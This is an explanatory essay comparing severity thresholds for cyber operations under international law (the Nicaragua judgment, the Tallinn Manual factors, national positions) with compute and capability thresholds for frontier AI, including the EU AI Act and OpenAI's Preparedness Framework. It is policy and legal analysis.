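# Setting Severity Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities and Incidents

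## What a severity threshold is and what it triggers

A severity threshold is a point on a measure of how serious an event or capability is. Events and capabilities below that point get no special treatment. Crossing it should trigger a response decided in advance.

Governments and international lawyers have spent more than two decades working on a severity threshold for cyber operations, the point at which a hostile act through computer networks is damaging enough that its victim may respond with military force. More recently, AI developers and legislators have begun to consider similar thresholds for AI systems that could help someone acquire a biological weapon or that might escape human control.

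The comparison is limited because states set thresholds mainly for other states, while AI developers mostly set them for themselves. A government that publishes its view of what counts as an armed attack is also warning potential adversaries. Legislation such as the European Union's AI Act is an exception, but much of the AI discussion below concerns companies that decide both what would oblige them to stop and whether they have reached that point. Lessons about measuring and deciding therefore carry over between the fields better than lessons about deterrence.

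### Five parts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a value, and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This definition covers what to measure and where to draw the line. In practice, someone also has to decide, based on some kind of evidence, that a case has crossed the line, and that decision has to have a consequence.

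The limit on lead in American children's products clearly shows all five parts of a threshold. The quantity is the lead content of any part a child can reach, in products for children 12 and under. The line is 100 parts per million. The evidence is a laboratory test, and people who disagree about the limit can still agree on how to measure the lead. The manufacturer initially decides whether the product passes, but the federal regulator can challenge that decision. A product that fails may not be sold.

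The other two cases are less comfortable. Under the law on cyber operations, a state may defend itself by force if it concludes from its own intelligence that an operation's scale and effects match those of a conventional armed attack. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it counts more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in a model's training. The Commission then treats the model as posing "systemic risk", which gives the developer extra duties, unless the developer can show that the model poses no such risk.

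Who decides whether a threshold is met can matter as much as where the threshold is set. Earlier AI rules in New York let each company judge whether the rules applied to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites them as a warning that a policy may have little effect if companies can exempt themselves.

### The vocabulary of the two fields

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The Charter thus sets two thresholds, one at which an act becomes unlawful and another at which the victim may use force in reply.

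Most states and the International Court of Justice regard only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* (*jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force). On this view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right of self-defence. The United States disagrees and treats every use of force as an armed attack. Separately, the Security Council can determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a breach of the peace exists, which allows sanctions or collective military action. The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack". The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) reported that states still had no internationally accepted criteria for applying these terms to cyberattacks.

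A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what such models can currently do, so the models that qualify change over time. An early British government definition referred to "today's most advanced models", and a later version dropped the word "today's". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) read the change as an acknowledgement that the frontier shifts as models improve.

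A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and companies have tried to keep that promise by publishing these frameworks. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a model poses meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards, so the company must strengthen them (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

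Governments at Seoul also wanted to identify their own thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, nobody had published an authoritative set that everyone accepts. California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for mitigating catastrophic risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The revenue cutoff separates companies by their ability to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, since small firms can build very capable ones.

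### What a threshold can measure

A line can attach to almost any link in the chain that runs from a tool to the damage it does.

A threshold for the use of force can be defined by the means used. Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of telegraphic, radio and other communications among measures "not involving the use of armed force", and a strict reader could infer that disabling a network never counts as force. Many governments look at the effects instead. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, cited opening a dam to flood the land below and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control as examples of cyber uses of force. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a focus on the ends achieved instead of the means. An effects-based threshold can cover tools invented after the rule was written, but it gives no firm answer until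 there are effects to assess.

Other rules are based on the target. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 on a non-binding norm that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. A victim usually knows what an intruder has hit before it knows the full extent of the damage. But under a test based only on the target, a brief nuisance at an electricity company would count as much as a national blackout. States that have explained their views tend to treat the target as one factor among several.

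A capability threshold applies earlier, because it is based on what a system can do and can be crossed before anyone has used the system to cause harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for danger, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model and are able to, and on how well society has prepared.

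National rules prohibit uses of AI more often than capabilities or outcomes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions that address a use, 24 that address a capability (ten of them in the United Arab Emirates) and 13 that address an outcome.

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of given severity. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best kind in principle, because they measure what people worry about. But aviation regulators can draw on data and well-understood failure modes, and AI developers have little of either. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability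 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build or release.

### Training compute as a first filter

Legislators have so far mostly used a cruder measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer can test capabilities properly only once the model exists, and can observe the impact on society only after release. A duty that applies during training needs a trigger that somebody can check by then.

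The EU's threshold is the main one in force. The current text of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission cites an estimate that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and allows the developer to argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

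Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models itself, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

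The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order that is no longer in force. Proposals for international agreements set widely different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, four of which include figures. Those four would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of them would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandfold spread among people with broadly similar aims suggests that nobody has a settled way to estimate danger from compute.

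A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) treated 10²⁵ FLOP as the frontier level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the frontier would be roughly ten times higher by the end of 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would catch many models that are no longer remarkable.

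The line can also miss capable models. Developers can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing power when it runs. The second model falls well under the European line. None of the regimes that Ansari reviews attaches any duty to computing power used after training, and they rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

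LawAI, a legal research group, accepts that any fixed threshold will become obsolete and concludes that regulators must be able to update it quickly. The Commission has that power, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. Koessler and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* all conclude that compute should serve only as an easily applied first filter to pick out models for closer examination. That seems right, because some mistakes that are tolerable in a first filter would be unacceptable in a rule that decides on its own whether a company may release a model.

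### Before the harm or after it

The law mostly judges cyber operations by the damage they have caused. Article 51 of the UN Charter ties self-defence to an attack that "occurs", and an effects-based test can only be applied once there are effects. States also cannot test each other's cyber arsenals, so an operation and its consequences are often the first things outsiders can assess. But lawyers still disagree about how early a state may act. Australia, for example, holds that a cyber activity can justify self-defence if it presents an imminent threat of damage equivalent to an armed attack.

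An AI developer can test a model before anyone else uses it. The Frontier Model Forum argues for setting thresholds even earlier, before development begins, because the harms that safety frameworks address can be severe and the safeguards may take a long time to build.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that together justify acting before any harm occurs: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single actor can see both the danger and the resulting damage. For example, a developer may notice its model helping someone work on a weapon but never learn what that person did next. Public health has long had a rule for such situations. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

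AI laws are often less forward-looking than the frameworks. Gomez and colleagues found that incident-reporting duties in the EU and California mostly begin only after someone has been harmed. On their reading of the Californian law, even the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if death, injury or property damage follows.

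### Too early and too late

Any threshold used under uncertainty can produce two errors. It can trigger a response too early, for something that doesn't warrant it, or it can trigger one too late to help or not at all. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but better evidence can reduce both.

The best position for a threshold depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a case is grave, *F* the loss from responding to a false alarm, and *M* the loss from missing a grave case. Responding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, so responding has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, a decision-maker should wait until 90% sure that the case is grave. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the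 threshold falls to 10%. Nobody has trustworthy values for *F* and *M* in either field, but the ratio between them clearly differs from one field to the other.

A government that mistakes espionage for an armed attack and replies with missiles may start a war, and its reply would breach Article 2(4). Waiting can also cause harm, but it usually leaves other options open. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), responses to cyberattacks have mostly been retaliation in kind, with some sanctions and arrests and little military escalation. All this favours setting a high threshold and requiring strong evidence, at least while most operations do limited damage.

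With a frontier model, adding safeguards too late tends to be worse than adding them too early. Safeguards that come too early delay a product, burden its developer and keep something useful from the public, but the company can usually lift them later. It cannot recall a model once people have copied the weights, and nobody can recall a released pathogen. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, acting on limited evidence could inhibit innovation, while waiting for enough evidence could mean intervening too late.

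The developer bears much of the burden when a threshold triggers too early, while the public bears most of the harm when it triggers too late. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Fixing a limit in advance makes that harder, but it also gives companies a reason to produce lower risk estimates.

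## When a cyber operation counts as force or armed attack

The test that governments now apply to cyber operations comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua, but that merely giving them money was not. The United States had argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador, whose own rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. The Court rejected this argument, partly because supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, even where it is an unlawful use of force, and so gives no right of self-defence.

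To distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force, the Court described them as "the most grave forms of the use of force" and looked at an operation's "scale and effects", but it set no numerical threshold. Sending armed bands into another state could count as an armed attack if the bands did what a regular army does, but a mere frontier incident could not.

### From guerrillas to networks

In 1999 Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, asked whether an attack through computer networks could be a use of force if it broke nothing and hurt nobody. He later wrote for the Lieber Institute that his answer rested partly on the Nicaragua judgment. If training guerrillas can be a use of force, then a state can use force without directly causing physical damage. But there was no accepted standard for drawing a lower line, so Schmitt proposed six factors for states to consider.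 After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most international lawyers set the question aside for other subjects.

It returned in 2007, when Estonia moved a Soviet-era war memorial out of the centre of its capital, Tallinn, and a wave of cyber operations hit the country, mostly from Russian territory. Estonia had joined NATO three years earlier. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and government lawyers across the alliance could not say whether the operations qualified. More cyber operations accompanied the war between Russia and Georgia the following year.

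In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn, asked a group of experts led by Schmitt to work out how existing law applied. They published the first *Tallinn Manual* in 2013. A second group wrote *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), whose 154 rules also cover peacetime law, but left the rules on force almost unchanged. Work on a third edition had begun by 2022.

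The experts adopted Schmitt's factors and added several more. They also extended "scale and effects" to uses of force. The Court had used the phrase only to identify armed attacks, but the experts thought it equally useful at the lower threshold. A government therefore asks whether an operation is comparable to a conventional use of force, and whether it is comparable to a conventional armed attack. This is easy when the operation has an obvious conventional counterpart, such as a plane crash, but otherwise the test gives little help. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, called "scale and effects" legally accurate but "of little practical use".

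### Instrument, target or effects

Lawyers could instead have kept a test based on the instrument, under which only a recognisable weapon could count as force. The drafting history of the UN Charter supports this test. The CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an online collection of legal commentary and national positions, recounts that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond military force. The test is also easy to apply, since weapons are easy to distinguish from economic measures such as tariffs. Schmitt argued in 1999 that the instrument had only ever been a convenient proxy for the kind of harm the drafters wanted to prevent, which in 1945 was caused by weapons. The proxy stopped working once somebody could use software to crash an aircraft.

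A test based only on the target would count some espionage as force, because spies also break into power companies and may only copy files. States also have no agreed definition of critical infrastructure, as the Government of Slovenia notes in one of the most recent position papers. Slovenia still regards deliberately targeting such infrastructure as a "valuable indicator" that an operation has reached the threshold.

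The effects approach prevailed partly because the Court had already ruled out a strict instrument test. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it stated that the Charter's provisions apply to any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed", and the first group of Tallinn experts relied on this statement. The effects approach was also easy for governments to adopt, because they could extend the rules of 1945 by analogy instead of negotiating a treaty. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, report that every state that has addressed when a cyber operation becomes force has looked at consequences. Australia includes indirect consequences if the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected them.

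A test based only on effects, however, would count some trade sanctions as force, because they can do a country more harm than a small air raid. Sanctions aren't generally considered force, so Schmitt chose factors that armed attacks usually have and economic pressure usually lacks.

### The factors

Severity is the most important factor. An operation that causes death, injury or physical destruction will count as a use of force almost regardless of the other factors, unless the harm is trivial. When there is no physical harm, a government considers how much the operation disrupted and for how long.

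Immediacy is how soon the harm arrives. Slow harm leaves time to negotiate or limit the damage, unlike the harm from a bomb. Directness depends on the number of steps between the act and the harm. An explosion kills people by itself, while sanctions work through prices and many people's decisions. Invasiveness is how far an operation penetrates systems the victim meant to keep closed, so breaking into a military network counts for more than overloading a public website. Measurability is higher when the victim can count the damage, as with wrecked machines, than when it has to estimate it, as with lost confidence in the banks.

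Unlike the other factors, presumptive legitimacy brings back part of the instrument test, because it depends on the kind of act as well as its effects. International law generally permits what it doesn't prohibit, and it doesn't generally prohibit propaganda, espionage or economic pressure as such. An operation that resembles one of these is therefore less likely to count as force.

The Tallinn experts' additions, some of which states suggested, go further in that direction:

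- **Military character:** whether the operation has a link to armed forces or to a military campaign.
- **State involvement:** how closely a government was involved, from its own agencies at one end to hackers whom it merely tolerates at the other.
- **Political environment:** whether the operation came during a crisis, when the same outage would look more threatening than in a quiet year.
- **Sign of future force:** whether the operation seems to prepare for a military attack, as disabling a radar might.
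- **The attacker's identity and its record of cyber operations**, which are two separate factors and help a victim judge what the attacker intends.
- **The target**, especially if it is critical infrastructure.

Several of these factors have nothing to do with the operation's effects. A government that considers the attacker's record and the political climate is estimating how dangerous its opponent is and what might happen next. This is sensible, but it means that two operations with identical effects can be classified differently.

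The factors are not binding on any state, and the Netherlands, which endorses them, explicitly calls them "not binding legal criteria". States also pick from the list and alter it. A 2022 handbook for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard uses Schmitt's six plus military character and state involvement, and says there is "no single formula". Germany mentions how well organised and coordinated the operation was. NATO's 2020 doctrine includes the reversibility of the effects, which matters a great deal for attacks on data because a victim with good backups may recover everything.

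### The gap between force and armed attack

A state that suffers a use of force short of an armed attack can still respond with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It can also take countermeasures, which means breaking an obligation it owes to the offending state, for example by suspending a treaty, to make that state stop. In the view of Slovenia and many other states, countermeasures may not involve force. In rare cases, the injured state can plead necessity, meaning that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

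The United States recognises no gap between the thresholds for force and armed attack. The argument for its position is that a gap rewards an aggressor who keeps each act of violence small. The law also already restrains the victim by requiring self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, so a small attack would justify only a small response. The argument for the gap is that even a small armed response can start a war. Finland's government defends the distinction on the ground that the Charter exists to prevent escalation.

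Most NATO allies distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary of a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the CCDCOE. Richard Visek, then the US State Department's acting legal adviser, acknowledged in a 2024 lecture that many other states make this distinction. Schmitt, an American, considers the US position less supportable.

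The disagreement matters more for cyber operations than for conventional ones. Norway has said that a ransomware attack on its banks could be a use of force. Because most states recognise a gap between force and armed attack, Norway can call such an attack illegal force without claiming a right to respond militarily. If the United States, which rejects the gap, adopted the same definition of force, it would be claiming that right whenever a military response was necessary and proportionate. A state that rejects the gap therefore has more reason to be careful about what it calls force than a state that accepts it.

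### Operations that break nothing

Nobody seriously disputes that a cyber operation can count as force if it kills people or destroys property on a large scale. Governments disagree about operations that only stop systems from working.

The number of governments with a published view has grown quickly. The European Union counts more than 100 states, but that includes states covered only by the joint declarations of the EU and the African Union. The Council of Europe counted 35 states and two international organisations with statements of some kind. Among NATO's 32 members, 17 had their own positions by early 2026, ten relied on the EU's declaration, and five had published nothing. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia has indicated that it will revise its own. In many of these documents, states say only that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace and do not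 specify when a cyber operation counts as force or armed attack.

France has gone furthest, saying in 2019 that an operation without physical effects might be a use of force, depending on factors such as who was behind it, how deeply it intruded and what it targeted. Even penetrating French military systems to weaken the country's defences could therefore be force. France also said that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or significant physical or economic damage". No state had previously said so clearly that economic damage might justify self-defence. France excludes operations whose effects are limited or reversible.

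Norway's 2021 position is nearly as broad on the use of force. It covers sabotage of power grids and telecommunications, and attacks on the financial system that cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation. The Netherlands accepts that an operation of this kind might be a use of force, but is more hesitant to call it an armed attack. The Dutch government agreed with its advisers that an operation without casualties or physical damage could "conceivably" be an armed attack if it seriously disrupted the functioning of the state. Some years later, in 2019, the foreign ministry told parliament that there was no international consensus on the point.

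In 2021 Singapore said that a cyber operation might be an armed attack even if it causes no death, injury or destruction. Its example was a targeted operation that causes a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure. Duration matters a great deal here, because an outage of several months could do as much harm as bombing the infrastructure, while an outage of an hour would be a nuisance.

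Germany is more reserved. Its 2021 paper says that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations don't count as force, and it describes those that could count by themselves as causing serious harm and possibly "massive casualties". It doesn't rule out operations that cause no physical damage, but it gives no example of one that would qualify.

Italy's position on the two thresholds seems inconsistent. On the use of force, Italy refers to physical damage, injury and death, and calls the inclusion of operations that merely stop a system from functioning "controversial", although it sees a case for including them. On armed attack, the higher threshold, its list of relevant results includes "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure". Read literally, a mere disruption might count as an armed attack even though it is unclear whether it counts as a use of force. That can't be right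 if every armed attack is also a use of force. Perhaps Italy means only disruptions as grave as a conventional attack, but the two passages show how hard it is to keep the thresholds consistent when both depend on analogy.

Finland and Ireland both say that the UN Charter should be read in the light of its object and purpose, but they reach different conclusions. Finland takes the purpose to be preventing escalation. It says that an armed attack must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage, and leaves the collapse of a financial system for "further consideration". Ireland concluded in 2023 that the Charter should be interpreted to fit a heavily digitised world, so seriously impairing critical infrastructure may be force even without physical effects. The two positions are compatible, because Finland is describing an armed attack, which has a higher threshold than the use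 of force Ireland is describing. But they show that appealing to the Charter's purpose doesn't settle how broadly to interpret it.

Slovenia's recent paper combines a broad view of force with a traditional view of armed attack. Slovenia says that purely non-physical effects may be force "under certain circumstances", but its examples of armed attack all involve injury, death or physical damage, such as a plane crash caused by an attack on an air traffic control system. It also accepts that several smaller operations may together amount to an armed attack. If there is a trend, it is towards this combination. States are becoming more willing to call a severe disruption illegal force, but few have followed France in saying that it might justify war.

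Schmitt has moved in the same direction. In 1999 he thought an armed attack required physical damage or injury. He now thinks severity matters more than the type of harm, and reports that officials in many governments privately agree. But their private agreement doesn't make law, and adversaries learn nothing from it.

### Three cases

The 2007 attacks on Estonia mainly flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic, making them unreachable on and off for about three weeks. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Observers estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. In the third case, which is hypothetical, a state's intelligence service breaks into another country's banks and disables card payments, transfers and cash machines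 for six weeks. The banks eventually restore all their records, and nobody dies as a direct result.

| Factor | Estonia, 2007 | Stuxnet | Six-week bank outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost services, no physical damage | About 1,000 machines destroyed, no injuries | Disruption of the whole economy, no physical damage |
| Immediacy | Minutes | Months | Hours |
| Directness | High | High | High for the outage, low for bankruptcies and shortages |
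| Invasiveness | Mostly low, since the traffic came from outside | Very high, inside a guarded nuclear site | High, inside the banks' core systems |
| Measurability | Downtime countable, wider cost uncertain | Machines countable | Failed payments countable, lost output uncertain |
| Presumptive legitimacy | Similar in aim to political pressure | No lawful counterpart | Similar in aim to sanctions, but not in method |
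| Military character | None evident | Target of strategic importance | None |
| State involvement | Suspected, not established | Widely reported, not acknowledged | Assumed |

Estonia is the easiest case because the Tallinn experts agreed that the operations fell short of an armed attack, and Estonia itself didn't publicly call them one. The lower threshold, use of force, is harder to apply. Article 2(4) applies only to states, so the operations could have breached it only if Russia or another state was legally responsible for them. Computers on Russian territory sent much of the traffic, but that doesn't prove that the Russian government directed it, and the factors can't be applied without such proof.

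Stuxnet destroyed equipment, and the Tallinn experts readily called it a use of force. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was enough to make it one, unless the operation could be justified as self-defence against a future Iranian threat. A column in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, places Stuxnet in the top category without qualification.

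Whether Stuxnet counts as an armed attack depends largely on which conventional operation it is compared with. If an air force had bombed the plant and destroyed a thousand centrifuges, most lawyers would have called it an armed attack even if nobody had been hurt. If a saboteur inside the plant had loosened a thousand bolts, many would have hesitated. Stuxnet used methods like the saboteur's to get results like the bombing's. A test based on effects should favour the comparison with bombing. But bombing also endangers people and visibly violates a border, and it's hard to say which of its features make it so grave.

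Iran would also have faced a practical obstacle in claiming self-defence. Schmitt explains that a state may use force only against an attack that is imminent or ongoing. Stuxnet worked by hiding the cause of the failures. If a victim takes months to discover an attack, and longer to identify the attacker, its right to respond may have lapsed, however grave the damage.

The states whose positions are described above would classify the bank outage differently. Norway could call it a use of force, and the Netherlands might. France could call it an armed attack if the economic damage was significant enough, although the recovery of the records would count against that. Singapore's example would cover it if six weeks is "long-term" and the banks are critical infrastructure. Under Finland's definition, it would not be an armed attack. If the United States decided that it was a use of force, it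 would also be recognising a right of self-defence. *The National*'s columnist holds that financial damage never justifies a military response, however large the damage is.

The Tallinn experts disagreed in a similar way about a cyberattack that crashes a major stock exchange. Some didn't regard financial loss as the right kind of damage for an armed attack. Others thought the catastrophic consequences of a crash were sufficient. Listing more factors could not have resolved this, because the experts disagreed about whether financial loss counts at all.

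### How well the test holds up

Critics can fairly object that a government can reach whatever conclusion it likes with a list this long. The factors have no fixed weights, the list is open-ended, and some factors can support opposite conclusions in the same case. In the bank example, a government that wants to retaliate can stress the operation's invasiveness and a state's role in it, while one that wants to avoid a conflict can stress the lack of physical damage and the resemblance to sanctions. Both would be applying the test correctly. Schmitt acknowledges that the experts offered the factors because they could not agree on a bright-line test.

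His defence is that the factors were never meant to be law. They describe what states are likely to consider when they judge each other's conduct, so a legal adviser can use them to predict how other governments will react. This defence is reasonable, and the objection has little force for physically destructive operations anyway, because severity outweighs the other factors. The factors are a plausible basis for prediction, but nobody has been able to check them against many cases. According to the CCDCOE's commentary, as of 2022 no victim of a disruptive attack on critical infrastructure had called it a use of force, and Brazil's government has observed that no state is generally understood to have made such a claim about any cyberattack. Governments avoided such language even for very costly attacks such as NotPetya in 2017.

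A second criticism is that experts wrote the manuals, but only states can make international law. They do so through treaties and through custom, which consists of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The experts worked independently of governments by design. More than fifty states and international organisations commented on drafts of the second manual at meetings sponsored by the Dutch foreign ministry, but only unofficially.

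Many states have since adopted the approach, and Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia cite the manual by name. This is the best answer to the criticism, but it is a little weaker than it looks, because government lawyers who had no view of their own and took the manual's haven't independently confirmed that the experts were right. Much of the evidence of acceptance also comes from Schmitt, who proposed the factors, directed the manuals and has since written several of the main surveys of states' views. His surveys quote governments directly, so readers can check them, and Kasper and Veersalu reached a similar conclusion about NATO allies. However, those allies are the states most likely to agree with a project that began at a NATO centre.

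Support is weaker in the United Nations. A working group open to all states spent five years on these questions and finished in July 2025. According to The National, negotiators removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force after some states objected. The final report reaffirmed the existing rules without adding to them. A permanent UN body has since taken over the discussions.

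A third criticism is that the effects approach assumes a thousand deaths are equally grave whether a missile or a computer virus caused them. If people don't see it that way, governments may not either, and a threshold based on effects would be a poor guide to what they will do.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this assumption with a survey experiment, described in Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and asked each to read about an attack on US critical infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) sets out nine scenarios, all involving a power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and led to economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Because the researchers varied the means and the effects separately, they could see whether the means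 mattered when the effects stayed the same.

In a survey about hypothetical attacks that killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliating with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider call this kind of divide a "firebreak", meaning that people treat cyberattacks as a separate category and conflicts that begin in cyberspace are less likely to spread.

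If the researchers divided the respondents evenly, only about 120 people read each scenario, so the gap of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The respondents were also Mechanical Turk workers, who are not a representative sample of Americans, and they were imagining something that had never happened. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may have been unable to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands, in which case a real one could quickly close the gap. They also suggest more lasting reasons for the gap: the attacker is harder to identify, deaths from a failed power grid come days later, and there are no explosions to see.

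Another survey, by the researchers Leal and Musgrave, found that support for harsh retaliation rose with the harm a cyberattack caused, according to The World's *Ladder theory Part II* (2022). Respondents thought that billions of dollars in economic damage deserved about the same response as several deaths. If voters think this way, France's inclusion of economic damage is closer to public opinion than a rule that counts only casualties and physical damage. A later experiment, *Responding to uncertainty*, varied the means of attack, its effects, and how soon and how certainly the victim could identify the attacker. The secrecy of the attack influenced support for retaliation most, and the experiment found no evidence that the scale of the damage mattered.

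These three studies reach different conclusions about whether effects matter, but none suggests that only effects matter. A lawyer can reply that the law determines when a state may use force, and that a public that prefers not to use force isn't disputing the state's right to use it. Someone could consistently believe that a deadly cyberattack is an armed attack and still oppose airstrikes.

The reply holds for any single case but weakens over time, because state practice helps make customary law. Kreps and Schneider report evidence from crisis war games that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to answer it with military force. Governments that hold back for political reasons don't concede that the law required them to. But if they keep responding to cyberattacks more mildly than to comparable physical attacks without explaining why, other states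 may reasonably conclude that the real threshold is higher than the published positions suggest.

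## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test new models for them, and which safeguards each capability triggers. Cyber law, by contrast, mostly deals with damage that has already happened.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) derives a threshold for biological and chemical weapons from a scenario in which terrorists without government backing want to attack people with a known agent. A lack of expertise might stop them, so a model reaches the threshold when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means that the help goes beyond what the novice could have got without the model.

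OpenAI can't ask novices to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so it uses substitute tests. Automated tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can use online tools, for example to order materials. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI can commission slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

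A model that refuses dangerous requests might score low on these tests and still be dangerous, because attackers find ways around refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find better ways to use the model.

If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to people it has reason to trust.

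The weakest step in this chain is inferring the capability from the tests. A model that can't answer written questions about laboratory procedure is unlikely to get a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all might also fail. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

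### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet all of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has or can build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale that OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
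- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

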